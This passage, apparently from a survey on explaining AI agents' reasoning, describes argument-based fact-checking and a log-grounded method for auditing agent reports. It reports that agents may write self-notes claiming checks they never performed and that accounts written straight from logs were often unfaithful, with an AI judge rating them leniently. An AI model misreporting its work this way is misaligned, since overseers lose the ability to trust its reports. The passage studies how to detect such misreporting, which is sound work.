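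Suppose an agent writes that a film shows an opacity and that the patient therefore has pneumonia. A second agent objects that the opacity is an old scar. The first two claims are no longer admissible on their own, because neither attacks the objection. The first agent adds that last year's film was clear, which attacks the objection and restores the diagnosis. Someone then adds a fact from the patient's records, that last year's film shows the same opacity. Facts can attack claims but not the reverse, so the system flags the first agent's statement about last year's film as contradicted, and the diagnosis loses its defence.

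The person can follow the dispute on a diagram, while the agents receive the contradicted claims as feedback and revise the document. But without the fact from the records, the false claim about last year's film would have stood, because admissible claims only have to be consistent. The classifier also makes mistakes. On short argumentative texts, the version Cakar and Kristensson deployed found 70% of the attacks, and 89% of the pairs it labelled as attacks were attacks. They demonstrated the fact-checking on a risk assessment, using facts they had chosen to contradict particular statements in it. They didn't measure whether the feedback made the assessment more accurate or whether the diagram helped people judge it.

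### Reports from execution logs

Vineis and colleagues developed a method that starts from what an agent did and checks each step against the log. It separates evidence the agent produced, such as its own notes, from outside evidence, such as a search result.

For example, an agent might have to compare a film with the patient's previous one. If it reports "no change" without having opened the earlier film or noted anything about it, the method labels that step "ungrounded". If the agent opened the earlier film, the step has external support. If the only evidence is the agent's own note that it made the comparison, the method labels the step "self grounded" and counts it as consistent with the evidence. A cautious reader would not count it that way, because models can write such notes without making the comparison.

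Fixed rules combine these judgments into a structured report with references to the log. A language model then writes a readable account from the report alone. To test this method, a human annotator wrote reference reports for 32 logs of agents answering questions. The method's reports reproduced 81.6% of the annotator's entries on average. When the same language model filled in the same kind of report in a single step, it reproduced only 6.1%. Under the strict scoring, a single error made an entire entry count as wrong.

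The annotator also preferred the readable accounts based on the method's reports to accounts that a model wrote straight from the log, and considered 46% of the accounts written from the log unfaithful. An AI judge was much more lenient. Of 23 accounts written straight from the log, the annotator gave 22% a good overall rating, while the judge gave 83% a good rating.

The structured report made the AI judge better at spotting unfaithful accounts. When the judge compared each account with the report, it flagged 14 of the 16 that the annotator had found unfaithful to the log. It also flagged about 20 of the 70 that the annotator had accepted, so a person would still have to review its warnings. This is the most direct evidence that one record can help both kinds of reader, but it comes from a small set of question-answering tasks. The report also can't include anything the log leaves out, such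 as the influence of a metal marker on a classifier that the agent consulted.

### What each reader needs

People and AI agents have many of the same needs, but an explanation has to meet them in different ways.

| Need | A person | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A short account in familiar terms, with the details within reach | A structured record of the same claims, in fields with fixed meanings |
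| Evidence | Sources and highlights that take less effort to check than solving the task | Pointers to films, log entries or data that the agent can open and test |
| Origin | The name of the system, and of someone who answers for its use | The sender, model version and sources, so that copies of one model don't count as independent opinions |
| Protection from persuasive errors | Errors that are easy to see, and enough time to look | A record of its own answer before it reads the explanation, and tests with both right and wrong explanations |
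| A way to respond | A chance to correct the reason as well as the answer | A standard way to ratify, refute, revise, reject or ask for clarification |
| A test of understanding | Predicting the model's output on new cases | The same test, on cases where different reasons would lead to different outputs |
| Grounds for reliance | Results on cases like the present one | The same results in a form it can process, and a rule for when to call a person |
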